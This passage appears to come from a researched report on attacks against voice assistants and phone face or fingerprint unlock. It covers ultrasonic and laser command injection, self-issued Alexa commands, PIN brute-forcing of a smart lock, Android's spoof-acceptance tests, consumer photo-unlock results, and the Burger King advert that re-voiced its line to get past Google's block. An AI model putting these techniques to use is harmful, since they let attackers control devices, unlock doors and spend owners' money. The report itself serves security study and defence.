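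The greatest distance at which a device responded varied from 2 to 175 centimetres. An Echo responded from 165 centimetres away, but the Audi responded from only 10. Two iPhones of the same model gave similar results, while results varied widely between iPhone models even though all ran Siri, which suggests that the microphone and its circuits matter more than the assistant. Noise reduced success. An Apple Watch always obeyed "turn on airplane mode" in office noise, but only 80 per cent of the time in simulated café noise and 30 per cent in street noise.

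These distances come from a laboratory where the target faced a specialised loudspeaker. A portable version built around a phone reached 27 centimetres. Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported that a similar attack worked every time on an Android phone three metres away and 80 per cent of the time on an Echo two metres away.

Turning up the power doesn't extend the range indefinitely, because loudspeakers distort sound in the same way as microphones. At high power, the attacker's loudspeaker turns some of the ultrasound into an audible command. Roy, Shen and colleagues (not the MasterPrint team) reduced this leakage in 2018 by splitting the signal across 61 loudspeakers. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that this gave a range of 7.6 metres in open space, but that obstacles such as windows would shorten it.

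### Through a table and from ordinary loudspeakers

Ultrasound also travels through solids. In SurfingAttack (2020), Yan and colleagues sent a command as ultrasound through a surface to a device resting on it, and the device's microphone recovered the command in the same way. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) gives the attack's range as 30 feet (about nine metres) at less than one watt. An attacker could hide the source under a table and leave. The attack works only if the owner puts the phone on that table, so it suits a meeting room or a café better than a stranger's home.

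NUIT (Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan, 2023) uses frequencies near the upper limit of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can produce. An attacker can therefore put a command in online audio or video for the victim's own equipment to play. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested planting commands in YouTube videos, but they thought frequencies just below 20,000 vibrations per second would not work, because the filter would let the carrier tone through along with the command and spoil the recording. NUIT suggests that attackers can overcome this problem.

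People are also more likely to notice near-ultrasound. *Acoustic Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that people become less sensitive to these frequencies as they age, so a child might hear a tone that an adult misses. When Zhang and colleagues played some of their commands through a phone's own hardware, enough sound leaked into the audible range that it resembled crickets. However, listeners would hear only chirping and may not suspect a command.

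### Commands sent by laser

Sugawara and colleagues discovered that microphones can respond to light as if it were sound. They aimed a laser at a microphone's opening and varied the laser's brightness to follow the waveform of a spoken command. The microphone produced an electrical signal like the one the spoken command would have produced.

To find out why a microphone responds to laser light, Sugawara and colleagues opened one and aimed the laser at its parts separately. They got the strongest signal by aiming at the chip that processes the microphone's output, and that signal disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque resin. But light on the diaphragm, the thin membrane that moves with sound, still produced a signal. They concluded that light creates a current in the chip and probably also makes the diaphragm vibrate.

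The researchers tested 17 devices using Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal assistant, with commands to tell the time, mute the volume, buy a laser pointer and open a garage door. A distance counted only if the device recognised every command three times in a row. They dropped the purchase command for Portal because its assistant never recognised the word "laser". The table shows some of the results for a 60-milliwatt laser and a 5-milliwatt one, which is the legal limit for consumer laser pointers in the United States.

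| Device | Greatest distance at 5 mW | Greatest distance at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 110 m or more | 50 m or more |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 110 m or more | 50 m or more |
| Echo Plus, second generation | 50 m | 50 m or more |
| Google Home Mini | Not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | Not tested | 10 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | Not tested | 5 m |
| Google Pixel 2 | Not tested | 5 m |

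For results marked "or more", the attack still worked at the end of the corridor, which was shorter in the 60-milliwatt tests for safety reasons. Success could fall sharply near a device's maximum range. The Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

The researchers also tested the laser in a harder, more realistic setting than a corridor with the target facing the beam. They aimed a 5-milliwatt beam from a bell tower at a Google Home 75 metres away, by a fourth-floor office window. The device still accepted the commands, although its microphones faced upwards and the beam had to pass through closed double glazing.

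The distance tests measured whether a device recognized a command, not whether the command was carried out. Sugawara and colleagues tested separately what an accepted command could do. They unlocked a Tesla without a PIN, through an unofficial link to the assistant, but could not start it without the key nearby. They also unlocked a Ford and started its engine, which stopped as soon as they shifted out of "Park". A smart lock on a front door required a PIN but allowed unlimited guesses, and the researchers opened it by having a synthetic voice try codes. At about 13 seconds per guess, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 36 hours.

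They describe using voice commands in the car and PIN tests, but don't report sending those commands by laser from a distance. A laser could carry the same words, but the beam would have to stay on the microphone throughout a long run of guesses. The guessing would also be easy to notice, because the speaker responds aloud to each wrong code unless the attacker has turned down the volume.

Phones were harder to attack, partly because they needed more light. Voice matching gave them little protection because it checked only the wake word, and the researchers found a synthetic voice that passed on each of the four phones and tablets they tested.

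### A speaker that obeys itself

Self-issued commands come from the target's own speaker, so the attacker doesn't need a loudspeaker or laser nearby. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that an Amazon Echo Dot obeyed spoken commands in audio it was playing. A remote attacker could publish a malicious skill, a third-party voice application for Alexa, and trick the owner into opening it. The skill would tune the Echo to the attacker's internet radio station, which could command many Echos at once.

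Somebody who had briefly been in the home could use Bluetooth instead. Pairing a phone or computer with the Echo took about 25 seconds and required no PIN. The visitor could reconnect later from outside. In tests at three households, the researchers reconnected from three to eight metres away, through one or two walls.

An Echo lowers its playback volume when it detects the wake word, which often made the rest of a long command too quiet to understand. Esposito and colleagues found a second flaw that kept the volume up, and used it for most of their tests of harmful actions.

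| Action | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Control smart lights | 14 of 15 |
| Call a chosen phone number | 11 of 15 |
| Buy something on Amazon | 5 of 5, once the wrong item |
| Change a linked calendar | 8 of 9 |

When Alexa asked for confirmation, a recorded "yes" was enough. But these rates overstate the danger from a remote attacker, because the volume flaw worked only over Bluetooth. Without the flaw, commands to dial a phone number never worked at medium volume in any of the three best synthetic voices, although shorter commands often did.

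The attack's main weakness is that people can hear it. In the household tests, everyone in the same room and nearly everyone in the next room heard the commands, but nobody two or more rooms away did. Esposito and colleagues tried replacing the speech with commands hidden in songs, but these rarely worked when the Echo played them. An attacker would therefore do best at night or when nobody is home.

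The researchers also used a malicious skill that posed as Alexa and recorded all 41 of the participants' requests. Everybody noticed the slow replies, but only one person became uneasy enough to restart the device. The participants knew that researchers had replaced their Echo and were watching them use it, so they may have tolerated faults that would otherwise have bothered them.

Amazon had not fixed the flaws in November 2021 but planned fixes for December. Threatpost later reported that the company had patched the self-issue vulnerability, quoting a statement in which Amazon says it "fixed the remote self-wake issue with Alexa Skills". Amazon links this issue to long silences, which malicious skills used to stay open unnoticed for more than an hour. The statement describes the remote route, which is separate from Bluetooth pairing.

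Amazon rated the report's severity "Medium", while INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), an entry in a Spanish database of known security flaws, gives it 9.8 out of 10. The higher score reflects how much control a successful attacker gains. It seems too high for the risk to an ordinary household, since the attacker must first visit the home or deceive the owner, and then needs a room where nobody is listening.

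### Filters, covers and several microphones

The most direct remedy for ultrasonic commands is a microphone that barely responds to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues point to the iPhone 6 Plus, which never recognised their test command and responded to the silent wake phrase only from two centimetres away. A device could also detect an ultrasonic command before its filter removes the ultrasound, then subtract the command from the recording. Both remedies require new hardware.

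Software can look for traces of the attack in the recording. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten recordings, and it correctly sorted the other 14 into ordinary and ultrasonic commands. Every recording was a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri", so the test is little evidence of how well the classifier would work on real speech in a noisy kitchen. Another method, EarArray, compares how strongly each of a device's microphones receives a command, because ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels.

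A device could also detect a laser by comparing the signals from its microphones, because speech reaches all of them but a narrow beam reaches only one. Sugawara and colleagues found no sign of this check in the devices they tested. They warn that an attacker might defeat it with several lasers or a beam wide enough to cover the whole device. Their wide beam worked from ten metres away but spread too quickly to work over long distances.

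An opaque cover is harder to get around. A barrier inside the microphone can block light while sound bends around it, as long as it also blocks infrared and ultraviolet. Cloth over the opening isn't always enough, since the fabric-covered Google Home Mini still accepted commands sent by light. Sugawara and colleagues expected thicker covers, such as the one on Apple's HomePod, to work better, but did not test them.

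None of these measures would have stopped an Echo from carrying out commands played through its own speaker, because the commands were ordinary audible speech. Esposito and colleagues suggest that a smart speaker should check its own output for the wake word and ignore any match. This should be easier than judging whether an unfamiliar sound is genuine, because the device has the exact audio it is playing.

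### PINs for locks and purchases

A PIN limits the damage however the command arrives, but only if the device caps the number of guesses, as a phone does with fingerprints. Alexa allowed three wrong PINs before requiring the owner to use a phone app. Google Assistant left the checks to the makers of the connected products, so the smart lock accepted unlimited guesses. It also accepted single-digit PINs.

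Someone listening can learn even a well-designed PIN when the owner says it aloud, and the PIN protects only the commands that require it. Sugawara and colleagues found that "unlock front door" might need a PIN while "open the garage door" often did not. Smart speakers also blocked purchases by unfamiliar voices but let those voices unlock doors.

Sugawara and colleagues suggest that an assistant could instead ask a simple random question before acting. A recorded "yes" would not answer the question, and an attacker with a laser in another building probably couldn't hear it. The question would be less useful against an attacker who had made the device call them and could listen through the call.

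### Ultrasonic tests from 2025

Recent research shows that microphones still respond to ultrasound. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) presents a portable, inaudible attack that uses metamaterials, structures whose shape controls how waves pass through them.

*SUAD* (2025) also tests attacks through a table. Its silent commands activated assistants on six smartphones in more than 89.8 per cent of attempts. The paper also describes a defence that disrupts the attack by emitting a different ultrasonic signal. In the reported tests, it blocked more than 98 per cent of attempts without interfering with normal speech. Someone would have to install and power the device wherever the phone lies, so a better microphone would be more practical for most owners.

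Neither study tests lasers or self-issued commands. The results above for those attacks date from 2019 to 2021 and cover particular microphones and versions of Alexa's software, so they can't show whether a speaker bought in 2026 is vulnerable. Replacing the assistant's language model would not by itself protect an old speaker, because its microphone would still produce a clear command.

### What a real attacker would need

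A thief with a stolen phone doesn't need silent commands, because they can speak to it in private. Silent commands are useful when the owner is nearby, but an attacker using ultrasound must then bring equipment within a few metres or hide it under a table in advance. That is plausible in an office, where the attacker can choose a victim and prepare, but it is a poor way to attack strangers' homes because the attacker would usually have to get inside first.

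An attacker with a laser can work from outside but needs a clear view of the microphone. A smart speaker on a windowsill stays in one place, and its lights can show the attacker whether a command has worked. A phone is a harder target because it moves around, needs a stronger beam and may have to be unlocked before it carries out a sensitive command. The equipment for Sugawara and colleagues' cheapest version cost a few hundred dollars, which would not deter a determined burglar, but the burglar would also need a speaker that controls a door with no PIN or a weak one. Breaking the window would often be easier. Moving the speaker out of sight of the window stops the attack.

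Attacks delivered through media or a malicious skill don't have these distance limits, and one recording or radio station can reach many homes. But the attacker has less control, because they can't tell who is in the room, how loud the sound is or what the assistant can operate.

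## Certification and consumer tests of phones on sale

Laboratory attacks usually cover only a few phone models. Running the same test on many models gives a better idea of how common a weakness is. Google sets a test for Android phones that measures how often biometric unlocking accepts a copy of the owner's features, such as the face or fingerprint. Consumer organisations use a simpler test, in which they hold a photograph of the owner in front of the phone.

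### How Android measures spoofs

Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* describes how testers measure the spoof acceptance rate (SAR). They first look for the system's weakest point. For face unlock, they try printed photographs, photographs and videos shown on a screen, and 3D-printed masks, varying the lighting and the angle. They also try the faces of people of different ages, sexes and ethnic origins, because a machine-learning model may be much easier to fool for some groups than for others. They then run the main test with each type of copy in the position that unlocked the phone most reliably.

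The main test needs at least ten people and at least ten tries for each. If *E* people enrol, the testers make *U* tries for each of them, and *S*ᵢ of the tries for person *i* unlock the phone, then

SAR = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*_E) / (*U* × *E*)

With ten people and ten tries each, seven unlocks give a SAR of 7 per cent.

A copy is valid only if it would unlock the phone with liveness detection switched off. This stops a maker from earning a good score by testing with blurred photographs that the matching software would not recognise anyway. It also means the SAR mostly measures liveness detection.

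The copies are fairly good. Testers photograph the face in the same light and from the same distance as at enrolment, which most thieves could not do. For fingerprints, they must at least work from a print lifted off a surface without the owner's help, and they may use a mould of the finger instead. Rascagneres and Ventura got their best results from direct moulds, so a maker that tests only with lifted prints may report a lower SAR than a laboratory would find with a mould.

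Chance also affects the result. Android recommends a margin of error of five percentage points, which according to its table takes 385 tries per person, or about 32 hours of work with ten people. Even then, if the measured SAR is 7 per cent, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 12 per cent, so a maker could in good faith put a phone in too high a class. Extra tries also don't make ten people representative of everyone who will buy the phone.

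### What each class may open

Android sorts biometric systems into three classes, and a lower SAR earns more privileges.

| Class | Overall SAR | When the phone requires the passcode | What the biometric may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 | Up to 7% | After 72 hours | The lock screen, apps, and actions that need a protected key, such as larger payments |
| Class 2 | 7–20% | After 24 hours, 4 idle hours or 3 failed tries | The lock screen and apps that accept this class, but nothing that needs a protected key |
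| Class 1 | 20–30% | After 24 hours, 4 idle hours or 3 failed tries | The lock screen only |

All three classes have the same false accept rate (FAR), 1 in 50,000 strangers, and the same false reject rate, 10 per cent. A buyer therefore can't tell from the FAR which class a phone belongs to or whether a photograph would fool it.

Classes 2 and 3 also need a secure pipeline, so that an attacker who has taken over the operating system still can't read the biometric data or feed in false data. BrutePrint attacked the link between the sensor and the processor instead of the operating system.

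The overall SAR combines several types of copy, and some may be accepted much more often than the total suggests. Android has separate limits for Level A copies, which take little time or skill to make, and for Level B copies, which are harder to make. In Class 3, the limits are 7 per cent for Level A and 20 per cent for Level B. Any single type of copy may reach 40 per cent, although Android strongly recommends no more than 7. These separate rates matter because a well-informed thief will use the type that works best.

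### From one try to several

The SAR describes a single try, but a thief gets several. The formula for guessing with strangers' fingers also works for copies if the SAR replaces the chance of a false accept. Both the formula and the table assume that the tries are independent.

| SAR | Tries | Chance of unlocking the phone |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, the overall limit for Class 3 | 5 | 30% |
| 20%, the overall limit for Class 2 | 3 | 49% |
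| 30%, the overall limit for Class 1 | 3 | 66% |
| 40%, the limit for a single type of copy | 5 | 92% |

The table's limit of three tries for Classes 1 and 2 comes from Android's rules. Android lists no such limit for Class 3, so the table uses five, the limit on Apple's devices. Some phones allow far more, such as the Samsung models on which Rascagneres and Ventura got 50 tries.

But tries with the same copy are not independent. A good copy tends to work repeatedly, while a fingerprint copy of the wrong size fails every time. A phone could have a SAR of 7 per cent because every owner's copy works in 7 per cent of tries, in which case a thief with five tries would succeed about 30 per cent of the time. The SAR would also be 7 per cent if the copies of seven owners in 100 always worked and the others never did, but the thief's chance would then be 7 per cent however many tries the phone allowed.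 Real phones probably fall between these cases. The individual counts *S*ᵢ would help to show where, but the SAR adds them together.

The thief must also find the position that the testers found during calibration, and each failed attempt uses up a try. A thief who has practised on another phone of the same model can avoid many of these failures.

### Why the limit is 7 per cent

The 7 per cent SAR limit dates from 2018, when Android had only two categories, strong and weak. In *Better Biometrics in Android P*, Mohan (2018), a security engineer at Google, explained that most fingerprint systems had a SAR of about 7 per cent, so this was a reasonable starting point for other biometrics. Mohan added that the limit could fall as sensors and software improved.

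By this reasoning, the 7 per cent limit for Class 3 reflects what sensors could do in 2018 rather than how much risk an owner should accept. A limit of 1 per cent would cut the chance of success over five independent tries from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent. On Mohan's figures, however, most fingerprint readers of the time would have failed it, and their owners would have had to type a passcode more often, which a thief can watch. If fingerprint readers have improved since, the case for a lower limit is stronger now, but the limit has not changed.

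Mohan's figure is also hard to reconcile with the success rate of about 80 per cent that Rascagneres and Ventura reported two years later. Part of the gap probably comes from the devices they left out of their average, but the gap also suggests that a SAR depends on the testers' skill as well as on the phone.

ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard on presentation attacks, defines how laboratories should test for these attacks and report the results, but it sets no pass mark. It requires separate results for each type of copy, so a good average can't hide one type that works well. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, does set pass marks, and accredited laboratories test biometric components against them.

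According to *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute also has a voluntary standard under which 2D face recognition may be wrong no more than once in 50,000 times. Which? suggested that the phones it had fooled with photographs might exceed this limit. But Android uses the same figure for its false acceptance rate (FAR), which measures how often a phone accepts a stranger. If the European limit also measures this, a test with photographs of the owner can't show whether a phone meets it.

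Google told Which? that phone makers alone choose the class of their biometrics and are responsible for meeting that class's requirements. It also said it was working with the GSMA, the trade body of the mobile network operators, on a security certification programme for smartphones.

### Inputs that the test leaves out

Android's face test mainly covers copies of the owner's face. Android acknowledges that the test omits other inputs, such as arrangements of LEDs or patterns that work like master prints. Nobody has yet shown that these inputs can fool face unlock with depth sensing, but Android says that nothing rules this out in principle. It promises to revise the test if somebody shows that they can.

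Neither the FAR nor the SAR covers an object that resembles no one and still produces a high score. The SAR of the best copy is therefore a minimum for the success rate of a thief who may show the phone anything, because the thief can always use that copy and may know of something better.

Master faces have transferred badly between models, and so far none is known to have unlocked a phone. But attacks that SAR and FAR don't measure have worked, such as the screen protector on the Galaxy S10 and the taped glasses that got past Face ID's attention check. A phone with an excellent SAR and FAR could still be open to either attack. Android asks testers to devise a test when a new attack appears, but they can only do so once they know about it.

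### Printed photographs

Consumer organisations don't try to find a phone's weakest point. In the tests described by Which?, the laboratory used a photograph of the enrolled person that was not particularly high-resolution, printed on ordinary paper with a standard office printer. A partner or colleague could easily obtain such a picture, but a pickpocket may not know whose photograph to look for.

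In April 2026, Which? published the results for all the phones it had tested since October 2022. Speight summarised them in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*. Which?'s Dutch counterpart, the Consumentenbond, published results in July, which TechCentral.ie reported in *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026).

| Organisation | Phones covered | Phones tested | Opened to a photograph |
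|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, earlier release | Tested since August 2022 | 48 | 19 (40%) |
| Which?, April 2026 | Tested since October 2022 | 208 | 133 (64%) |
| Consumentenbond, July 2026 | Tested since June 2023 and still on sale | 133 | 92 (69%) |

By coincidence, 133 is both the number of phones that failed Which?'s testing and the number of phones the Consumentenbond tested.

The failure rate in Which? tests rose from 53 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2024, then fell to 63 per cent in 2025. Which? has tested about 60 phones a year on average, so few that the fall in 2025 could easily come from the choice of models. The rise in 2024 is harder to explain by chance alone, but Speight notes that the figures reflect the models that Which? picked. They don't measure how many phones in use would fail, because popular and rare models count equally.

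The Dutch Consumentenbond unlocked 43 per cent of the phones it tested in 2023, according to TechCentral.ie. Kulche (2023), an electronics expert at the organisation, wrote that it had already fooled 43 per cent four years earlier.

The British and Dutch organisations' results agree closely, but they may not be independent. In 2023, both organisations counted phones tested since August 2022, and both listed the Xiaomi 12T Pro, the Xiaomi 13 and the Nokia X30 5G as failures. The overlap could be due to a shared laboratory programme, but two organisations that test popular phones would also overlap without one. Until someone confirms where the tests took place, it is safer not to treat the Dutch figure as independent confirmation of the British one.

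Some expensive phones failed the Consumentenbond's test, including the Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra at 1,250 euros and an Oppo phone at 1,300 euros. Which? also fooled phones in the Galaxy S25 range, but not the newer S26 series. All of Apple's phones passed in both organisations' tests.

### How a phone can fail and still follow the rules

A phone fails the Which? consumer test if a photograph unlocks it, but it may still comply with Android's rules, which allow a Class 1 phone to accept up to 30 per cent of spoofs overall. If a Class 1 phone accepts a photograph 30 per cent of the time and the tries are independent, a tester with three tries has about a two in three chance of unlocking it.

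Android allows any single type of copy, such as a photograph, to fool a phone in up to 40 per cent of tries, so a phone that opened to a photograph nearly every time would not comply. Which? wrote that its laboratory had fooled the phones "easily and repeatedly", which could mean a rate above or below that limit. Which? would have to publish how many tries it made on each phone and how many succeeded for readers to tell.

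Some phones may also never have had their SAR measured, because Android did not require makers to test it for Class 1 systems until Android 13. A maker's own test may miss the weakness too. Nokia said it had found no problem with printed pictures, although Which? had unlocked two of its phones with them.

Which? suspected that the phones it fooled were in Class 1, and Nokia and Fairphone confirmed this for theirs. Honor and Motorola replied that they offer face unlock for convenience, and Motorola added that the phone requires a code after a restart or four idle hours. The code requirement is a weak defence against a thief who acts within minutes, and the ban on payments is a better one. Which? reported that in Britain a phone can make contactless payments of up to £45 through Google Wallet without being unlocked, but larger payments need Class 3.

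A lock screen protects more than payments, though. Speight points out that a thief who gets past it can read messages, send emails and use the email account to reset passwords for other services. Restricting Class 1 to the lock screen therefore gives less protection to owners whose apps have no lock of their own.

Makers and consumer organisations disagree about whether a warning about weak face unlock is enough. Sandra Molenaar, director of the Consumentenbond, told TechCentral.ie that phones should have good face recognition or none. Which? accepts weak face unlock if the phone clearly warns during setup that a photograph or a similar-looking person could open it. By that standard, Xiaomi gave an adequate warning on 26 vulnerable phones, but Motorola and OnePlus did not on a combined 27. OnePlus disagrees, because its users must read a statement that mentions similar-looking people and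 objects before they can turn on face unlock.

A warning helps only if the owner reads it and has a convenient alternative. Most of these phones offer a fingerprint or a PIN, which Speight recommends switching to. An attacker can copy a fingerprint, but that takes far more work than printing a photograph.

### How recent Pixels pass without a depth sensor

Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use an ordinary flat image, as the failing phones do, but they pass the photo test and meet Class 3. Speight credits advanced machine learning without explaining how it works. In principle, even a flat image contains clues that distinguish a face from a picture of one, such as the texture of paper, the glare of a screen or the way light falls on skin. A model trained on many examples of both could use these clues.

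The Pixels show that a phone can reject a printed photo without a depth sensor, so lacking one doesn't excuse a phone that an office printout can unlock. Their Android biometric class is better evidence than their pass in the Which? test, because Android's protocol includes videos and masks and is designed to find the weakest point.

Software may explain Samsung's progress too, but passing the photo test doesn't put a phone in Class 3. Biometric Update's *Apple adds limited facial unlock to foldable iPhone without Face ID* reports that face unlock on all Galaxy phones is Class 2, so it can't be used for payments in Samsung's wallet app.

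### A photograph and the iPhone Duo

Apple's phones owe their record in these tests to Face ID, which the folding iPhone Duo lacks. In November 2026, a few days after Apple began testing camera-based face unlock on the Duo, the Chinese news report *博主实测翻车* (快科技, 2026) said that a blogger had unlocked the phone with a single photograph. 快科技 published the same text on at least two large Chinese news sites, so the copies count as one claim.

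The evidence is thin because the report relies on a video by a blogger it doesn't name, and gives neither the method nor the number of tries. A short video also can't show whose face the phone had enrolled. Engadget, however, failed to open the phone with a photograph, and AppleInsider's *Apple's face unlock for iPhone Duo works well, avoids Android's issues* (2026) states flatly that a photograph can't trick it. T3's *Apple adding face unlock to iPhone Duo at last* says a static flat picture will unlock the phone, but presents this as a consequence of the missing depth sensor and describes no test.

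These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. If a photograph worked in 20 per cent of independent tries, a tester who tried three times would have about a 50 per cent chance of seeing only failures, while a blogger who kept trying would eventually film a success. The video, if genuine, shows that a photograph can work, and Engadget's trial suggests that it doesn't work every time, but neither gives a success rate.

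*„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID* (alexolma, 2026) quotes a statement that Apple sent to the technology site Gizmodo. Apple said that the feature is about as accurate as Touch ID, which a stranger has a 1 in 50,000 chance of unlocking. That figure doesn't show how well the feature resists photographs of the owner. Apple also said that the feature lacks the protections of Face ID and Touch ID, but called it one of the most secure face unlocks that use an ordinary camera.

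Apple explained the risk to users more fully in the next test version. Its warning, quoted by T3, says that the feature is less robust against "sophisticated spoofing attacks" and that someone who looks like the owner may be able to unlock the phone. IT之家's *苹果首款折叠 iPhone Duo 新特性，iOS 27.3 将支持外屏前摄解锁* adds that Apple recommends Touch ID or a passcode when security matters more. Because a printed photograph is hardly a sophisticated attack, the warning doesn't make clear whether Apple expects the phone to reject one.

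Apple has restricted face unlock on the iPhone Duo to the lock screen, much as Android restricts Class 1, although Android's classes don't apply to iPhones. According to Shivam, in *Apple tests face unlock on iPhone Duo in iOS 27.3 beta*, it also works only when the phone is closed and the owner has recently used Touch ID or the passcode. Its limit of 45 idle minutes is much shorter than the four hours in Class 1. A thief who takes the phone out of somebody's hand would still have time to try a photograph, but one who finds it an hour after the owner last used it would not.

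Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) reported on 4 December that developers had received the third test version of the software on 30 November and that the public release would probably follow in the middle of December. The blogger's video and Engadget's trial both date from the second test version, and Apple could change the liveness detection before or after the release without changing the camera.

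## Broadcasts and everyday sounds that set off assistants at home

Evidence about voice assistants in people's homes is less systematic than evidence about phone unlocking, which consumer organisations can test by holding the same kind of photograph up to hundreds of phones. Some of it comes from news reports about advertisements and programmes that set off viewers' speakers. Most of the rest comes from researchers who played ordinary television to speakers for many hours and counted accidental activations, in which an assistant wakes when nobody meant to address it.

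### The Burger King advertisement

On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second commercial in which an actor in a staff uniform says, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" A Google Home speaker near the television would wake, look up the question and read out the start of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. This phrasing was needed because "What is a Whopper?" produced a dictionary definition of the word.

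Somebody had edited the Wikipedia article before the commercial ran. The BBC's *Burger King advert sabotaged on Wikipedia* reports that an account called Burger King Corporation added phrases such as "America's favourite burger" on 4 April, and that other editors quickly removed them. A second account, Fermachado123, rewrote the opening sentence as an appetising list of ingredients. The name resembles that of Fernando Machado, who ran the company's brand management, but the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that Burger King would neither confirm nor deny that he had made the edit. *Fernando, governance, and rugby* (Smallbones, 2021), in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, says that the text had changed again by the time the commercial ran on television. Some viewers may therefore never have heard the version the company wanted.

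Anyone who could edit the Wikipedia article could change the speaker's answer to the commercial's question. One version of the article listed cyanide as an ingredient, and another called the Whopper "the worst hamburger product" the chain sold. Burger King told the Associated Press that it was not behind the negative edits and had been trying to restore its preferred text. Journalists who briefly changed the article found that a Google Home was reading out their words within minutes.

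About three hours after the launch, the commercial stopped working. Speakers still lit up when it played but did not answer, although they would answer if their owner asked what a Whopper burger was. Google never publicly confirmed that it had blocked the commercial, but this behaviour suggests that it had, and that the block was triggered by the recording rather than the question. The speaker's own detector still accepted "OK Google", and a later check rejected the request.

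Burger King bypassed Google's block the same night with new versions, which ran during two late-night talk shows. A spokeswoman told the BBC that the company had revoiced the line with a "different intonation". A new performance of the same words produces different audio, so it would get past a check for one particular recording. The company also claimed that the new commercials "100% triggered the smart speaker technology", but it didn't say how many speakers. LS:N Global's *Burger talk* says Google responded 48 hours after the first airing. This seems to conflict with the three hours that reporters observed on the day, unless it refers to a later block on the revoiced versions.

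In *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*, Price (2017), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, called the commercial "malware disguised as TV ads". Price argued that it made speakers record private conversations and send them to Google, where police might obtain them without a warrant. The speakers did record without their owners' consent, but only for a few seconds after the wake word, while the actor was talking, so most of the recordings probably contained little except the commercial.

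American regulators did not act. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Fortune (2017) that his group had earlier asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate always-on devices and that the commission had declined. The commission would not comment on Burger King. The most prominent objection came from Wikipedia, where nine editors wrote an open letter about the company's violation of the site's policies. Marketing Dive reported that Wikipedia wanted an apology. According to Consumerist's *Wikipedia Editors Condemn Burger King For Edits Related To Google Home Stunt* (2017), the rules forbid promotional text in articles and require paid editors to disclose who pays them.

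The advertising industry received the campaign more favourably, and D&AD's *Google Home of The Whopper* lists nine D&AD awards for it. But when Machado left the company in 2021, the trade magazine PRWeek ranked the commercial first among his three biggest misses.

### Doll's houses and cat food

Burger King seems to have been the first large company to set off other people's speakers on purpose, but broadcasts had been setting off devices by accident for years. In 2014, Microsoft ran a commercial in which the actor Aaron Paul switches on his Xbox One games console by voice. Owners complained online that his command had switched on their consoles too. In February 2017, Google's Super Bowl commercial for Google Home woke speakers in viewers' homes. Reisinger (2017) quoted one owner who wrote that it "kept setting mine off", though it was unclear whether any speaker had carried out a command.

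The best-known case began when a six-year-old girl in Texas asked her family's Amazon Echo for a doll's house and Amazon delivered one. In January 2017, Jim Patton, a presenter on the San Diego station CW6, remarked on air, "I love the little girl saying, 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Viewers then told the station that their own Echos had tried to order doll's houses.

Only the girl's order is known to have gone through. Patton told The Verge that he didn't think any viewer's device had completed a purchase, and Amazon said that customers had to confirm an order before Alexa placed it. Some retellings went further. PhoneArena wrote in *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home to list the ingredients of a Whopper* that several speakers "started the process" of ordering, and LS:N Global wrote that the broadcast caused Echos in several homes "to place orders".

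In September 2017, characters in the first episode of the cartoon *South Park*'s 21st season repeatedly gave commands to Alexa as a joke. Viewers posted accounts and videos of their own speakers setting alarms and adding obscene items to shopping lists, though adding an item to the list did not order it.

In Britain, an Amazon commercial for the Echo Dot included a request to reorder Purina cat food, and a viewer complained to the Advertising Standards Authority that their Echo Dot had responded by ordering some. The viewer cancelled the order. Amazon told the regulator that it marked its commercials so that they wouldn't trigger devices, and that customers had to confirm an order before it went through. In February 2018, the regulator found that the commercial had not broken its rules.

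| Broadcast | Reported effect | Completed purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox One commercial, 2014 | Consoles switched on | None reported |
| CW6 news, January 2017 | Echos tried to order doll's houses | None confirmed |
| Google Super Bowl commercial, February 2017 | Google Home speakers woke | None reported |
| Burger King commercial, April 2017 | Google Home speakers read out the Whopper article | None reported |
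| *South Park*, September 2017 | Speakers set alarms and added to shopping lists | None reported |
| Amazon cat food commercial, ruling in February 2018 | One Echo Dot began an order | None, the viewer cancelled |

These reports show that an ordinary television can set off a smart speaker in a home that no researcher has arranged. The laboratory attacks left this in doubt because researchers chose the loudspeaker, the distance and the noise in the room. The reports can't show how often it happens, because people whose speakers didn't respond had no reason to post about it, and nobody counted the speakers within earshot. They also provide little evidence about theft or damage. Nobody behind these broadcasts was trying to open a door or spend a viewer's money, so the lack of completed purchases doesn't show that a deliberate attempt would have failed. Esposito and colleagues found that a recorded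 "yes" can satisfy the Echo's spoken request for confirmation.

The actors in these broadcasts spoke real wake words and commands in plain English, and the assistants generally understood them correctly. None of the broadcasts used adversarial noise like the kind researchers have hidden in songs. Burger King's commercial was still an adversarial example in the broad sense, but Patton's San Diego remark was not, because he didn't design it to set off assistants.

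### How a speaker can recognise a commercial

Even an assistant that recognises every word needs a way to distinguish its owner from a commercial. Amazon's main method is acoustic fingerprinting, which identifies a specific recording. *Why Alexa won't wake up when she hears her name*, which Amazon published before the 2019 Super Bowl, explains the method.

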